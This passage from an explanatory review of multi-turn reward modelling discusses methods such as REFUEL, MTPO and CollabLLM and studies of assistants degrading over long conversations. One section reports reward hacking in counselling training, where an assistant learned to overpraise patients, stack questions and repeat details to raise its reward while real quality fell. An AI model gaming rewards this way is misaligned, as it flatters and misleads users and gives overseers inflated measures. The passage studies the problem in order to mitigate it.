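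A more serious problem for the question of early turns is that the rejected copy is also worse in its last exchange. A reward model that reads only the last request and the last reply can see that the reply answers a different question. Once it has learned this, the earlier exchanges have little left to teach. If the last reply alone puts the chosen conversation 3 points ahead, the Bradley–Terry probability is

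$$\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$$

The gradient that widens the gap is then about 0.05, a tenth of what it was when the scores were equal.

The best-of-N test can't rule out this shortcut. All the candidates for a given message share the same history, so the part of the score that depends only on the history cancels out here too. A model that had only become better at matching replies to the latest request would also produce better conversations.

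Both problems are fairly easy to check. Researchers could score held-out MUSIC pairs with everything before the last exchange removed. If accuracy hardly fell, the model would not need the earlier turns. They could also generate pairs in which the assistant answers altered instructions early in one conversation, but both conversations end with the same request and the same good reply, so only the history differs. Even these pairs would not teach a model to keep track of a nut allergy, because MUSIC's altered instructions make the assistant misread the latest message rather than forget an earlier one.

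### Using whole-conversation scores to train an assistant

Whole-conversation scores matter more when they guide an assistant's training. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of the usual approach, which takes conversation histories from a dataset and trains the assistant only on the last reply. In use, the assistant has to continue from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes, and these may be quite different from the histories it trained on. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift.

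Their method, REFUEL, has the assistant talk to a simulated user and then returns to a random point in the conversation. From there, the assistant writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues each conversation to its end. A reward model scores both finished conversations, $c$ and $c'$. Training minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(c) - r(c')\big]\right)^2$$

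Here $x$ is the history up to the point where the conversations split, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the assistant's probabilities before and after the update, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If the conversation that continued with $y$ scores higher, the assistant becomes more likely to write $y$. A single continuation is a noisy measure of a reply's long-term value, since the user might have responded differently, but it is correct on average.

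Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with three versions that used the same kind of update but took conversation histories from the dataset, trained on only the last reply, or did both. The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant to its starting model, Llama-3-8B-it.

| Histories in training | Replies trained | First reply | Fifth reply | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
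| From the dataset | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| From the dataset | Any | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The assistant's own | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| The assistant's own (REFUEL, first round) | Any | 54.6 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

By the fifth reply, REFUEL is 11 points ahead of the usual approach, and using the assistant's own histories accounts for most of that lead. Covariate shift is a plausible explanation, but the training data also differ in length. Only about 3% of the dataset conversations have five exchanges, compared with 20% of the simulated ones, so the assistant may have improved at fifth replies because it had more training on them. With 500 test conversations, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

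REFUEL depends on a reward model that can judge a whole conversation. In this experiment, Gao and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, without adapting it. Suppose the assistant suggests walnut pesto in turn 4 and the user doesn't comment. If the reward model's score depends mostly on the last exchange, the finished conversations with and without the suggestion may get the same score, and REFUEL then can't penalise the suggestion.

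### Comparing finished conversations directly

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that labels for single turns can be misleading. If a user asks a vague question, a direct answer may look better than a request for details. A labeller can't tell whether the request was worthwhile without seeing what the user says next and how the assistant uses it. They therefore collect one preference between two finished conversations.

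The experiment used simulated lessons in which a small language model, the teacher, explains a topic to another model, the student. Although the paper's title mentions human feedback, the preferences came from Gemini Ultra, not from people. One teacher was trained with a reward model that had learned from comparisons of single replies, and a second with a reward model that had learned from comparisons of whole lessons. The second teacher gave the better lesson in 82% of comparisons when it had 3 billion parameters, but in only 55% when it had 770 million.

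Shani and colleagues also tried a compromise. They continued the lesson from each of two replies and labelled the replies by how the lessons turned out. In comparisons judged by a smaller model, the teacher trained on these labels did about as well as one trained on ordinary single-reply labels. Shani and colleagues suggest that these labels go out of date as the teacher changes. REFUEL avoids this by generating new conversations in each round.

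Their main algorithm, MTPO, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two finished conversations and estimates the probability that one is better. A single score can't represent preferences that go in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. MTPO looks instead for an assistant $\pi^*$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

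The assistant trains against itself while staying close to its starting model. A variant of MTPO beat the teacher trained with the whole-lesson reward model in 86% of comparisons at the larger model size and 71% at the smaller one.

These results support labelling whole conversations, but they don't show that the reward model used the early turns. In the published examples, the student in the good lesson thanks the teacher near the end for a clear explanation, and the student in the bad lesson ends by complaining. A reward model could learn a lot from the student's last few messages.

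### Rewards that look ahead

Training can also take later turns into account without a reward model. In the method of Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few exchanges after each candidate reply. The reward for a reply $y$ to a history $x$ is the average value of the resulting conversations, where $f$ stands for the simulated future:

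$$R(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(x, y, f)\big]$$

$R^*$ combines task success (such as whether the final code passes its tests), a length penalty, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is.

In one test, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The first reply gave code immediately and also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The second asked about the user's preferences. The code scored higher when a judge rated only the immediate reply, but the questions scored much higher when the reward took into account the next two or three exchanges. In the dinner-party conversation, the same approach could reward the assistant for asking about the budget in turn 2, even if the answer only became useful in turn 7.

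The trained assistant solved 16.5% of mathematics problems and produced working code 13% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 11% for a model told to ask clarifying questions. The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative to these low starting points. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time than with the untrained model.

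One participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. A single comment is weak evidence, but it illustrates a gap in the method. Because the method looks ahead, it rewards a question if the answer helps later, even when that answer is already in the conversation history. The length penalty discourages such repetition only slightly.

### Assistants also exploit rewards over several turns

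Gao and colleagues found a sign that a higher reward doesn't always mean a better conversation. In a second experiment, with user questions fixed in advance, the reward model gave the version trained on dataset histories and last replies a higher average score than it gave REFUEL, 0.93 against 0.87. But GPT-4 preferred that version to the starting model in only 70.4% of conversations, compared with 79.6% for REFUEL.

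*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) examines this problem in mental-health counselling. During multi-turn training, the assistant wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was their average score. The reward rose throughout training, but the assistant's score on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell.

The assistant learned to stack several questions in one reply, overpraise the patient's insights, end with formulaic questions, and repeat details the patient had already given before getting to the point. The repetition points to a risk when people train reward models to give more weight to context, because an assistant can learn to show that it knows the history without using it.

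A penalty for repeating a habit helps only if it is large enough. Suppose a stacked question adds 0.3 to a reply's score, and the reward model deducts 0.1 for each earlier reply with the same habit. The average gain over four replies is still positive:

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0}{4} = 0.15$$

To counter such habits, the researchers have a language model look for them during training and write penalties for them. A judge checks the replies, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward. With these penalties, the benchmark score stayed high.

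Adding better preference data worked less well. The researchers retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs, each matching a good reply against one with a known bad habit. The reward model's pairwise accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. An assistant trained on the reward model's scores developed mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose, then fell. MUSIC also adds pairs that contain one kind of flaw, so it might have the same weakness. Nobody appears to have tested whether a reward model trained on whole-conversation pairs is harder to exploit.

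### Assistants get worse over several turns, for several possible reasons

If reward models neglect the history, the assistants trained on their scores might too. Assistants do get worse as conversations grow, even when they don't need the earlier turns. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request twice, once alone and once after up to seven related exchanges, which could help but weren't necessary. GPT-4.1 compared each model's two replies. If the history made no difference, the reply with history would win half the time.

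It won less than half the time for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5.2 (47.6%), GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B (34.0%). The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%. All ten are older than today's strongest assistants.

Graf and colleagues also measured this for a smaller Olmo model at different stages of training.

| Training | Reply with history wins |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.1% |
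| Then DPO on single-turn pairs | 35.0% |
| Then DPO with 10,000 multi-turn conversations added | 41.2% |
| Then DPO with 20,000 added, partly of another kind | 44.2% |

The problem was therefore present before any preference training, and DPO on single-turn pairs slightly reduced it. This is evidence against preference training as the main cause, at least in this model. Adding multi-turn conversations helped further. In the run with 10,000 of these conversations, the new user messages came before an existing request, so the pairs probably still differed only in the final reply. Such pairs may help somewhat with multi-turn training if their histories are longer, even when those histories contain nothing essential.

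An assistant's own earlier replies can also hurt its performance. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 48 mathematics problems piece by piece, over four to nine messages. The models received either the full dialogue or only the user's messages. Including the models' own replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 89.6% to 68.8% and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 95.8% to 85.4%, which could be due to chance.

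In longer dialogues, three models had to keep track of budgets, stock and similar quantities across 100 user messages. Accuracy fell from about 60% on the first five questions to about 10% after the twentieth. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy on the later questions was 65% to 71%. The summary was shorter than the history, left out the models' earlier mistakes and meant they no longer had to calculate the quantities themselves. The experiment can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the improvement.

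As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike in wording, and its reasoning became only slightly less coherent. A reward model that scored these replies mainly on how they read would probably miss the errors. But Şenol used small or older models and tasks with exact answers, and didn't test any reward models.

Neither study separates the reward model's effect from other possible causes of the decline. Graf and colleagues point to the scarcity of multi-turn training data, which also affects supervised fine-tuning, and Şenol's results could come from poor bookkeeping or from models repeating their own mistakes. To find out how much the reward model contributes, researchers would have to train two copies of the same assistant on the same conversations, one using a reward model trained on final-turn pairs and the other using a reward model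 trained on whole-conversation pairs. Li and colleagues have two reward models that would nearly fit this design, but used them only to select replies.
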